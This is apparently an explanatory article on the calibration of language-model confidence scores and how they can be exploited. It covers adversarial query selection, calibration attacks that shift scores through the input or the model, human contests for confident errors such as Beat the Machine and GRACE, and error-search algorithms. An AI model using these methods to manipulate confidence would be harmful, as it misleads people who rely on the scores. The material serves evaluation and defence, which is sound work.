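# Chosen questions and manipulated confidence: how miscalibrated language models can be exploited

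## Confidence, calibration and the choice of questions

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one from that distribution. It will answer almost any factual question fluently, whether or not the answer is correct, so developers often want a *confidence score* with each answer, a number between 0 and 1 estimating the chance that the answer is correct. Software can then use high-scoring answers as they are and send the rest to a stronger model or a person.

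A scheme that relies on a model's confidence scores needs them to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of answers with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other value. Researchers test this on a fixed set of questions, but users choose their own, and some may benefit from the model being confidently wrong. They can search for unaltered questions on which its confidence exceeds its accuracy (*adversarial query selection*). If they can tamper with the input or the model, they can also shift the score without changing the answer (a *calibration attack*).

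A wrong answer with a high confidence score is a *confident error*; older papers call it an "unknown unknown". In an example from *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025), a language model answered with 93% confidence that Geoffrey Hinton won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The winner was Michio Sugeno.

### Where the score comes from

*Token-probability confidence* uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. Suppose the answer consists of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ and follows some text $x$. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean

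$$c=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)^{1/n}$$

so that a long answer does not get a low score merely for being long. A variant shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and computes $P(\text{True})/(P(\text{True})+P(\text{False}))$.

However, these probabilities depend on all the text before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only what preceded it. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a guess and a probability. Across the 20 pairs of model and question set, the average score was below accuracy in 18 after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the longer prompt.

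*Verbal confidence* is a score that the model states in its reply. In their experiment, Kim and Kang prompt the model to give its best guess, followed by a number from 0 to 1 for how likely that guess is to be right. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, which is useful because companies often withhold token probabilities from customers, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. Verbal scores have a known bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that a chat model is more confident in its own answer than in the same answer when it comes from the user.

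The remaining method is *agreement among repeated samples*. The operator runs the model several times on one question, with some randomness, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the share that agree as the confidence score. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested this on one open model, with 16 runs for each of 1,500 short factual questions. A correct answer outscored a wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with 56% for verbal confidence and 60% for the true-or-false variant. The obvious drawbacks are that the method needs extra runs and that a mistake the model makes in all 16 of them gets a score of 1.0.

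*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that agreement among a model's answers will be calibrated in base models (models not yet tuned into chat assistants) if the model can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone. It also predicts that letting the model reason step by step first can break this calibration. The prediction of calibration covers only questions like those in the training data. Every claim about calibration has some such restriction because of how the term is defined.

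### Calibration is an average over questions

Let $X$ be a question together with the model's answer, let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $f(X)$ be the confidence score. The questions come from a *query distribution* $D$, which fixes how often each kind of question comes up. In the definition that Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, use, the score is calibrated with respect to $D$ if

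$$P_D\big(Y=1\mid f(X)=p\big)=p$$

for every value $p$ that occurs. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers usually sort $N$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf is the average score in it. An ECE of 0 means that accuracy and confidence match in every bin. (The result depends somewhat on how many bins one chooses, which is one reason why ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score, the average of $(f(X)-Y)^2$.)

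The query distribution determines both how much weight each bin gets in the ECE formula and which questions share a bin. Within a bin, underconfident answers offset overconfident ones, so only the net difference counts toward ECE. Matta and colleagues give an extreme example, a confidence score that always equals the model's overall accuracy. This score has zero calibration error on the distribution used to measure that accuracy, but it carries no information about any individual answer.

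### State capitals and academic citations

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions, each with confidence 0.80. Half are about the capitals of US states and half are requests for citations to academic papers, a pair of topics taken from Detommaso and colleagues.

| Questions | Number | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 500 | 0.80 | 475 | 0.95 | 5% |
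| Academic citations | 500 | 0.80 | 325 | 0.65 | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.80 | 800 | 0.80 | 20% |

The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, with an ECE of 0. A person who asks only about citations gets 35% errors where the score implies 20%, so the ECE for that person is 0.15. The ECE is also 0.15 for someone who asks only about capitals, but that person gets fewer errors than the score implies.

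If a share $w$ of the questions is about citations, accuracy is $0.95-0.30w$, so confidence exceeds accuracy by $0.30w-0.15$. This gap is zero only at $w=\tfrac12$. Changing $w$ changes the mix of questions but not the model or its scores.

The citation questions form an *overconfident region*, a set of similar questions on which average confidence exceeds accuracy. Detommaso and colleagues stress that a model can be perfectly calibrated overall and still have such a region. They propose multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a specified set of overlapping groups. Rescaling the scores as a whole would not help here, because any rule that depends only on the score must adjust 0.80 the same way for both topics.

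### Overconfident regions in real models

Real models behave like this too, though less neatly. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) reports an ECE of 0.02 for a combination of five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, but a higher ECE for each of the five alone. Small samples account for some of the difference, but the pattern held on another benchmark with more questions per category.

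Subject labels are only a rough guide to where a model goes wrong, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, used an algorithm to find regions of miscalibration. It learns to place questions near one another when the model's confidence errs in the same direction on them, then averages the errors locally. They tested 48 pairings of twelve models with four benchmarks. In 18 of them, the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. A region that large is not hard to find, although some of these regions are underconfident and therefore no use to someone looking for errors. In several model families, calibration was more uneven in larger models. The experiments used base models, whose scores spread over a wider range than those of chat models.

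The evidence on recent commercial models comes from smaller tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 of these models 200 private multiple-choice questions. The worst calibrated, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. It was slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having seen the thing in question, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

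Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a chart-reading quiz. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and got 97.1% right, which looks like near-perfect calibration. On a separate set of financial questions over a folder of documents, the same model correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups, but 66.7% of those that needed five, though there were only seven of these, each run three times. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The questions a model does worst on are not always those with more steps. On the chart quiz, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro got 92.6% of the two-step questions right and only 67.6% of the one-step ones, with average stated confidence of 97.8%.

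The largest gap comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state that chance for each. They removed entries that were already settled or made no clear claim, which left 87. The model's average stated chance was 0.617, but it solved only 9, a rate of 0.103, and the ECE was 0.513. The model chose these questions itself, without an adversary. Its stated chances still carried some information about which conjectures it would solve, since a conjecture it solved had a higher stated chance than one it did not solve about 71% of the time.

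### How far selection can go inside a calibrated score

Even a well-calibrated model would not be safe unless it were also certain about everything, though these cases might suggest that poor calibration is the only problem.

Consider a perfectly calibrated model and look only at its answers with confidence $p$. A fraction $1-p$ of them is wrong. Now let someone isolate a fraction $a$ of these answers, by whatever means. The wrong answers among them cannot make up more than $1-p$ of the original group, and they cannot exceed the isolated part itself, so the error rate in the isolated part is at most

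$$\min\Big(1,\ \frac{1-p}{a}\Big)$$

and a chooser who packs in as many wrong answers as will fit reaches this maximum. With 1,000 answers at confidence 0.9, for instance, 100 are wrong. A selection of 250 that contains all 100 has an error rate of 40%.

The bound is a special case of a result about worst-case groups. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) study the highest average loss in any subgroup that makes up at least a fraction $a$ of the population. This equals the average loss over the worst fraction $a$, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the chooser can sort answers by whether they are actually correct, this worst fraction includes right answers only once it contains all the wrong ones, which gives the formula above.

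Their version also shows how ignorance limits the error rate a chooser can reach. Someone who can sort questions only by certain attributes has to work with the average error rate for each value of those attributes. In the capitals and citations example, $p=0.80$ and citations make up $a=0.5$ of the answers, so the bound is 40%. Sorting by topic yields 35%, because 25 of the 200 wrong answers are about capitals. Asking fewer questions doesn't raise that rate for someone who knows only the topic, but someone who could spot the individual bad citations would reach 100% by choosing only those.

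A bet shows how much this advantage is worth in money. Matta and colleagues describe confidence $p$ as the fair price, in dollars, of a contract that pays 1 dollar if the answer is correct. A contract that pays 1 dollar if the answer is wrong then costs $1-p$ dollars. Suppose the model's operator sells the second kind of contract at that price, and the chooser decides which answers to bet against. The average gain per contract, in dollars, is the error rate among the chosen answers minus the price. For $p=0.9$ the price is 0.10 dollars, and the best a chooser can do is as follows.

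| Fraction isolated, $a$ | Highest error rate | Gain per one-unit payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.90 |

At $a=0.25$ the gain of 0.30 is three times the stake. A bettor who had to take every contract would break even, so the profit comes entirely from the freedom to decline. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes an older observation about weather forecasters that fits this result. Someone who accepts bets that look favourable by a calibrated forecaster's probabilities cannot lose in the long run, but if the forecaster is uncalibrated, some bets that look favourable will lose. The guarantee for calibrated forecasters assumes that nobody selects the days. It fails if the other party picks them and has more information about the weather than the forecast reflects.

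When the model is badly overconfident on a whole kind of question, the chooser can exploit it without knowing anything about individual answers. Betting against all 87 of Khaitan and colleagues' conjectures at the model's stated odds would have cost about 33.3 units and paid out 78, a gain of roughly 0.51 units per contract.

Detommaso and colleagues note that once the question and answer are fixed, correctness may be fixed too, so that the "true" probability is 0 or 1. A confidence score that always gave that value would leave the chooser nothing to exploit. Any score strictly between 0 and 1 groups some right answers with some wrong ones, and anyone who can tell them apart has an advantage.

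### What an adversary controls and has to know

Research on attacks against machine learning has mostly studied small alterations to an input, such as changes to a photograph that no person would notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues for a broader view, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The paper also distinguishes attackers by where their starting input comes from. The most restricted attacker receives a random input and can make only undetectable changes to it, while the least restricted can submit any input. The ability to choose a question is therefore separate from the ability to alter one, and an attacker may have only one of them.

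For confidence scores it helps to sort adversaries by what they control.

- **The question.** This adversary asks ordinary, unaltered questions and needs no more than any user has. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks, calls this capability query access.
- **The wording or pixels of the input.** Here the adversary rewrites a prompt, inserts text into a document that the model will read, or changes an image. The aim may be to move only the score.
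- **The model.** An adversary who can modify the parameters or slip examples into the training data can build the misreporting in.

NIST also classifies attackers by what they know about the system, from white-box attackers, who know everything including the training data, to black-box attackers, who can do little more than submit queries and read the results. For attacks on confidence, knowing the truth matters at least as much, because someone who wants to collect wrong answers must be able to recognise them or check for them. Checking is often far easier than answering. Someone who knows no functional analysis can still look up whether a cited paper exists. The conjectures are at the other extreme. Attempts to solve them ran from August 12 to September 1, 2026, and the accepted solutions were checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs.

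Some attackers do not need to know which answers are correct. An attacker can make a confidence score useless by pushing it to 0.5 for every answer, right or wrong. To make a particular error look reliable, however, the attacker must know that it is an error.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a great advantage if the attacker must commit first, since any fixed procedure for producing inputs defines a distribution that the defender can sample and train on. An operator whose users always ask about citations can measure accuracy on citations and correct the confidence scores. But if a chooser watches the corrected model and then switches topics, the operator has no fixed distribution to correct for.

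### The objection from hand-picked questions, and the acceptance threshold

As a matter of definition, none of this is a failure of calibration, which guarantees nothing about hand-picked questions. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, follows the statistician Philip Dawid in defining calibration relative to a selection rule, which picks out some of the days on which a forecaster makes forecasts. The forecaster is calibrated for that rule if the average difference between outcome and forecast tends to zero over the days the rule picks. Each set of rules gives its own notion of calibration, and the fact that a forecaster is calibrated under one set implies little about whether they are calibrated under another.

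The objection also makes the last row of the betting table much less damaging. Matta and colleagues observe that every positive score is too high on wrong answers, but this is true of any model that ever errs. Marking the answers first and then presenting the wrong ones shows only that the model makes errors. The rule "ask about citations" is different because it doesn't require marking the particular answers first and it works on new questions. An ordinary user, such as a librarian, might also follow it without any ill intent.

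The objection therefore shifts responsibility to whoever uses the score. Users usually set an *acceptance threshold*, the confidence above which a system or person uses an answer without further checking. Setting a threshold from benchmark results assumes that future questions will resemble the benchmark. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 accepts all 1,000 answers, of which 20% are wrong, but for a user who asks only about citations, 35% are wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.85 rejects every answer, including those about capitals, of which 95% are correct.

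Li, Khandelwal and Guu measured how often such thresholds fail. They set one threshold on the combined MMLU questions so that 90% of accepted answers would be right, then applied it to narrower mixtures of subjects. It met the target on 64% of the mixtures for Google's PaLM2-Large and on 59% for Meta's LLaMA-65B. Both models are old, but the cause does not depend on the model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) finds that a threshold that keeps the average error rate below 10% can still allow a much higher rate on hard questions. More test data would not fix this, because the threshold controls only the average, while someone asking hard questions cares about the error rate on those questions.

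A stricter threshold for accepting answers does not reliably help either. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which examines consensus among language models answering medical questions, notes that accepting more answers can lower the error rate among those accepted, depending on how the errors are distributed. It sets separate thresholds for unanimous and contested questions, because a single threshold that is valid on average can be badly off within each group.

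The selection bound gives a rough idea of how low a model's error rate must be to protect against someone who is good at choosing questions. If a fraction $e$ of all accepted answers is wrong, someone who can isolate any fraction $a$ of them can raise the error rate among the answers they select to $\min(1,e/a)$. Keeping that rate within a limit $r<1$ requires $e\le a\,r$. For example, to hold errors to 10% against a person who can isolate any tenth of the accepted answers, the error rate across all accepted answers must be at most 1%.

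## Contests in which people look for confident errors

Anyone who wants to exploit a model's confident errors must first find some, and checking answers at random is slow. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) illustrates this with a firm that keeps its clients' advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. The firm uses a classifier, a program that assigns each page to a category and gives a confidence score. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier gets 5% of pages wrong in each category. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had passed as harmless, and would also find about 1,000 false alarms. Nobody reports the missed pages, so the firm may never hear of them.

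Reviewers usually save time by checking the pages on which the classifier is least certain. This finds more errors, but the firm already knew from the low scores that those pages might be misclassified. The researchers set up a contest and paid people to look for errors the classifier had made with high confidence.

### Paying more for confident mistakes

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They submitted addresses of web pages they expected the classifier to get wrong, and trusted judges decided what each page contained. The first version of the contest paid 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier misclassified.

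The researchers needed several attempts to make the contest work. At first, players waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing the classifier's result immediately. Players then looked for harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages it missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the classifier was wrong about them. The researchers therefore split the contest in two, so that someone looking for missed hate speech could not earn a bonus for false alarms.

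The last change was to the payment. An error made with confidence near 100% earned the full 50 cents, and an error made with lower confidence earned proportionally less. (A page that the classifier got right but hesitantly, at 60% for instance, also earned a small bonus.)

If a classifier is calibrated, a fraction $1-p$ of the pages it classifies with confidence $p$ are errors. A player who picks at random among these pages earns an average of $50(1-p)$ cents per page from a flat payment of 50 cents per error. If the payment is proportional to confidence, at $50p$ cents per error, the average falls to $50p(1-p)$ cents. A player who already knows that a particular page is an error gets the full $50p$ cents.

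| Confidence $p$ | Flat payment, random pick | Scaled payment, random pick | Scaled payment, known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20.0 cents | 12.0 cents | 30.0 cents |
| 0.95 | 2.5 cents | 2.4 cents | 47.5 cents |

Even with the scaled payment, someone picking at random still earns more from cases where the model has low confidence. The rule only encourages players to look for confident errors if they can recognise an error. In this contest most people could, since reading a page is usually enough to tell whether it is hateful.

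By the end of 2011 the researchers had adjusted the rule again. The lecture slides *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) describe a rule that gives the highest reward for confident errors the researchers could not already predict and a medium reward for those of a familiar kind. Players who had found a weakness in the classifier tended to keep using it, and the slides give pornography in several languages as an example.

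### What the players found

For comparison, the researchers divided the range of confidence scores into equal bins and drew the same number of pages from each. They ran both procedures on the hate-speech classifier and an adult-content classifier.

| Classifier | Errors in the sample | Errors among players' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

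The errors also differed in severity. Most errors in the sample were near misses, but in 25% of the players' errors the classifier had labeled an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence. Roughly one submission in 15 was therefore an error at full confidence, and the researchers paid at most 50 cents for each.

These percentages don't measure how hard the players had to search. Players saw the classifier's output before they submitted a page and could drop failed attempts, while the reviewers of the sample had to count every page. But the sample was a demanding comparison, because drawing equally from each bin picks up far more uncertain cases than the classifier normally handles. Ipeirotis puts the error rate of players' submissions at 10 to 100 times the base rate.

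The researchers next tested whether the errors followed a pattern. They trained a new model on some of the pages that players had found, and it did well on the rest of those pages but poorly on the errors from the sample. A model trained on the sample also did poorly on the players' errors. The players had apparently found whole regions of errors that ordinary sampling missed. Some of the pattern may come from the players themselves, since a person who repeats a successful trick submits similar pages, which are easy to learn from. This hardly matters to an exploiter, who wants a repeatable trick.

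Ipeirotis reports that the team could not add the newly found errors to the existing classifier without making it worse overall. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science about a longer 2015 version of the paper, he explained that standard tests rest on the same "closed world" assumption as the model they test. Both draw on the data at hand, while people can imagine cases that the data lacks. By then he was asking financial analysts to invent forms of misconduct that a detection system might miss.

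A 2019 follow-up, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, combines human and automated search. An algorithm learns simple rules that roughly describe when the model is confident. Each worker then sees one rule and tries to find a case that contradicts it.

### Quiz questions written against a model

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models and has people write new questions instead of looking for existing pages. The format comes from quizbowl, a team trivia game in which a moderator reads out a paragraph of clues about one answer, starting with the most obscure. Either team can interrupt, or "buzz", at any point. A correct answer earns 10 points, while a wrong interruption loses 5 and lets the other team hear the rest. The confidence at which a player buzzes is therefore an acceptance threshold, which a good player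 has to set well.

Six experienced writers and ten editors prepared the questions. After each sentence, their screen showed the current guess of GPT-3.5 (an OpenAI model), its confidence, and whether that was high enough to buzz. They were told to keep the guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, while making sure that most people could answer by the end. They were also told to keep the model's confidence low when its guess was right, but were encouraged to use clues that drew confident wrong guesses. For example, one question has the answer "three" and uses clues from Chinese literature. GPT-3.5 solved an early version of a clue about the number of characters in the name of a classic text, so the editor revised the question until the model answered incorrectly.

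Writers received a flat 5 dollars per question, so their basic pay, unlike in *Beat the Machine*, did not depend on the model's confidence. The call for the *2024 Competition* added cash prizes for the best questions and sets, and invited questions that are difficult for machines but that skilled people can still answer.

The finished collection has 243 questions with 1,236 sentences of clues. Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7b-Instruct) used them to play 93 matches, 55 of them between people and a model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers substantially more often than the human teams, especially early in a question. The best quarter of the human teams buzzed correctly at more than twice the rate of the best model. Even so, GPT-4o won all four of its games at one of the three sites, according to QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*, the organisers'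 results page.

### Buzzing thresholds from ordinary questions

A model has no buzzer, so the researchers chose a confidence threshold at which it would interrupt. They measured confidence as the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the guess. Using a 2023 contest between expert players and ChatGPT on ordinary questions, they picked the thresholds that gave a model the best chance of answering correctly before the average player. These were −0.03 for the GPT models and −0.05 for Mistral, or probabilities of about 0.97 and 0.95.

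They then used these thresholds on questions written to mislead a model. The matches are a fair imitation of what happens when operators set a threshold on a benchmark and then let users ask what they like. They are less fair as a contest between people and models, because a human team that noticed how misleading the clues were could wait longer before buzzing, while the models' thresholds stayed fixed. A threshold fitted to questions like these would have prevented some of the models' wrong buzzes.

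A higher threshold would also have reduced the models' correct buzzes, which were already too few. The researchers separately surveyed fifteen players, who wrote down a guess after every clue and said whether they would buzz. For most of a question, people were more than 50% likely to buzz when their guess was right, while every model stayed below 45%. The models were also typically more likely than people to buzz when wrong, so moving one threshold up or down cannot correct both faults.

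### CALSCORE and the calibration errors

Sung and colleagues propose a score, CALSCORE, that penalises a model most for being confidently wrong while people are still unsure. At clue $t$, let $g_t$ be 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let $c_t$ be its confidence. Let $h_t$ be the number of correct buzzes by human teams up to that clue, divided by all their buzzes up to that clue. The score for question $q$ is

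$$\mathrm{CALSCORE}_q = 1-r\big(\mathbb{E}_t[(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t]\big),\qquad r(x)=\frac{\sigma(x)-\sigma(-1)}{\sigma(1)-\sigma(-1)}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the clues and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The function $r$ only rescales the average so that it runs from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better, and the score for the whole collection is the average over questions.

Suppose a question has two clues. After the first, no human team has answered ($h=0$) and the model is wrong with confidence 0.9. After the second, $h=0.8$ and the model is right with confidence 0.9. Without the human weight, the two terms cancel and the score is 0.50. With the weight, the terms are −0.90 and 0.18, which average −0.36, and the score rises to 0.69.

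All six models the researchers scored have a larger error with the human weight than without it. The design partly causes this, because models tend to be right late in a question, when the weight is small.

A more serious problem with CALSCORE as a measure of calibration is that it rewards exaggeration. Lower scores are better, and if a model has a 60% chance of being right at a single clue that no human has answered, its expected score is 0.44 if it reports 0.6 and 0.40 if it reports 1. The best report is 1 whenever the chance is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. A perfect score requires a model to be right, fully confident and ahead of every human team. CALSCORE is therefore better read as a measure of how useful a model's confidence would be to a quizbowl team.

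The ECE figures are easier to interpret. Sung and colleagues computed them over all clues, using ten bins, for both verbal confidence and token-probability confidence, which here is the average probability of the tokens in the guess.

| Model | Version or release | ECE, verbal | ECE, token probability | CALSCORE, verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.224 | 0.353 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 0.259 | 0.388 | 0.588 |
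| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | July 2024 | 0.392 | 0.339 | 0.719 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | July 2023 | 0.570 | 0.829 | 0.803 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 0.693 | 0.397 | 0.843 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | May 2024 | 0.784 | 0.677 | 0.881 |

These calibration errors are large. GPT-4o got only 54% of the questions right after hearing every clue, and Mistral was much weaker, so Mistral's ECE of 0.784 means it stated high confidence even though most of its answers were wrong. The error also depends heavily on how the confidence score is obtained. For the small Llama-3.1 model, verbal confidence has nearly twice the calibration error of token probabilities, but for GPT-4o, verbal confidence has the smaller error.

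### Clues that misled the models

The models did best when a clue contained a name, however obscure, that was closely tied to the answer. They identified telomeres (the caps at the ends of chromosomes) from the protein TRF2, and Brooklyn from the neighbourhood of Midwood. Their calibration was worst on clues that described a thing without naming it, such as descriptions of pieces by the composer Maurice Ravel that didn't give their titles, and on clues that fit several answers at first sight. A question about fish as a symbol in Buddhism caused trouble because other animals are Buddhist symbols too.

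A name in the question can also mislead a model. One question about the novelist Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about a local author, Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players worked out that the question was about Walker. When the correct answer was Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe", and no human player gave an answer so far off. Literature was the best subject for the human players and the worst or second worst for every model.

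An exploiter could use these patterns without seeing the model's scores. For example, they could write new questions that describe a work without giving its title, much as they could ask only for academic citations.

### Difficulty or overconfidence

It is hard to tell how much of GRACE's calibration error comes from clues that raised a model's confidence and how much from clues that lowered its accuracy. As with the state capitals and citations, a different mix of questions can raise the ECE while the model's confidence stays the same. If writers only discarded the questions a model gets right, the model would be overconfident on the rest, even though the writers had found nothing that makes it more confident.

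Separating the two would require a comparison with ordinary questions of the same difficulty. GRACE compares its questions with those in TrickMe, an adversarial collection from 2019, but only on length and accuracy. The results for human players partly substitute for the missing comparison. For most of a question, the bottom three quarters of players were less accurate than the top models, yet they typically had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes. Low accuracy alone would not produce that difference. However, the players were practised at the game, and the fixed thresholds also put the models at a disadvantage in this comparison.

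Other experiments show that models can be either overconfident or underconfident on hard questions. On the open conjectures used by Khaitan and colleagues, which nobody had written to mislead a model, the expected calibration error was more than twice that of GPT-4o's verbal confidence on GRACE. The stronger models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested reported 25% confidence, the score for "I don't know", when a question was unanswerable, even though their guesses were right far more often than that. Someone looking for confident errors therefore needs questions that are hard but don't seem hard, and a clue with a familiar but irrelevant name is a good candidate.

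### Whether the questions work on other models

Writers tested the clues in GRACE on GPT-3.5, and the questions were still difficult for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In 2018, QANTA, the project that organises these contests, had writers stump its own system and then gave the questions to a stronger system called OUSIA. An exploiter may therefore be able to prepare questions on one model and use them on another.

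TrickMe's questions were adversarial in 2019 but had become fairly easy by 2023. GPT-4 answers 80% of them correctly after 60% of the clues, compared with 31% of GRACE's questions. GRACE's questions may also become easier over time.

Models of the same generation can also differ greatly in how they respond to the same trap. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four frontier models on questions about recent news, first in ordinary form and then with a factual error built in. Accuracy on the ordinary questions ranged from 88% to 96%. On the questions with errors, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 8 to 51 percentage points, GPT-5 scored only 19%, and two models that had tied were 15 points apart. These figures are for accuracy, not confidence, but they suggest that an exploiter would benefit from testing a question on the specific model they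 are targeting.

### The contests of 2025 and 2026

GRACE's models are old, and two later rounds of the contest used somewhat newer ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 matches in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI systems. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and the questions again came from writers who worked against a model. The AI systems were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes, and the humans on 20.0% of theirs. One question began with a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI system buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ. In the rounds where teams could discuss the AI systems' suggestions, decisions based on the systems' confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time.

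QANTA's organisers want systems to decline questions they are likely to get wrong. Their 2025 call for entries says that a model that answers 75% of questions correctly and is convincingly wrong on the rest will do worse than one that answers 66% correctly and declines the rest. The leaderboard's scoring would rank the two models the same way. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong buzz loses 0.5, so the first model would average 0.625 points per question and the second 0.66.

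The 2026 contest, held in June, added images to the clues. QANTA asked for questions that were adversarial for AI but solvable by experts, and paid $5 for each accepted question. According to QANTA's *Prizes and Awards*, the most adversarial question earned its writer another $50, and the most adversarial set earned $100.

*Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the system with the highest overall score. It used GPT-4.1-mini for the buzzer questions and buzzed only when the model stated a confidence of at least 0.90. Under the leaderboard's scoring, a buzz gains points on average when the chance of being right exceeds one third, so a threshold of 0.90 shows how little the developers trusted the model's lower confidence scores. They had chosen the threshold on a small set of practice questions,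 where every buzz that met it was correct. In the official evaluation, 72.5% of the buzzes were correct.

If the stated confidence had been calibrated at the moment of buzzing, at least 90% of the answers would have been correct. The buzzing rule may account for part of the shortfall. A system buzzes at the first clue where its confidence passes 0.90, which is often an early one. A model could be right 90% of the time across all clues where its confidence is that high and still be right less often at the first. The rule therefore selects among the model's confident answers even when nobody chooses the questions.

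Das and Provath's list of failures resembles GRACE's. The model confused closely related answers, such as Frodo with Bilbo and Nick Carraway with Jay Gatsby. It was also overconfident when a clue was little more than a number or measurement. The developers added an instruction that kept confidence low in such cases unless a name, a formula or several independent clues supported the answer.

The 2026 contest provides less evidence about calibration than GRACE does. QANTA's *Computer Rules* require systems only to decide at each point whether to commit, and a numerical confidence is optional and unscored. The leaderboard does have a calibration column for the discussion rounds, based on the average distance between confidence and correctness (1 or 0). Like CALSCORE, this measure rewards extreme reports. One system in the table has 0% accuracy and 100% calibration, as it would if it always gave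 a confidence of 0.

No contest of this kind yet seems to include the strongest models of late 2026, but ordinary tests give some reason to expect that such a contest would still find confident errors. Sánchez tested models with questions about a folder of documents. In the version without added distractions, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same version. Newer models also don't always score better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worse calibrated than Google's models of the previous generation, although within a generation the larger model always did better.

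## Algorithms that search for confident errors

The players in these contests guessed where a model would fail. An algorithm can also predict this, using the results of earlier checks. It starts with a large pool of inputs that the model has already labelled or answered, but no information about which results are right. Someone who knows the right answers, called an *oracle* in this literature, can check a limited number of them. After each check, the algorithm selects the next input to send to the oracle.

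### Treating groups of inputs as slot machines

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues proposed the first such algorithm in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016). They illustrate the problem with an image classifier trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour is enough to separate the two groups, so the classifier learns to rely on it and confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Errors like this come in clusters, so once a check finds one mislabelled white dog, other pictures of white animals are worth checking too. The method would do no better than checking at random if errors didn't cluster or if the available features couldn't tell white dogs from white cats.

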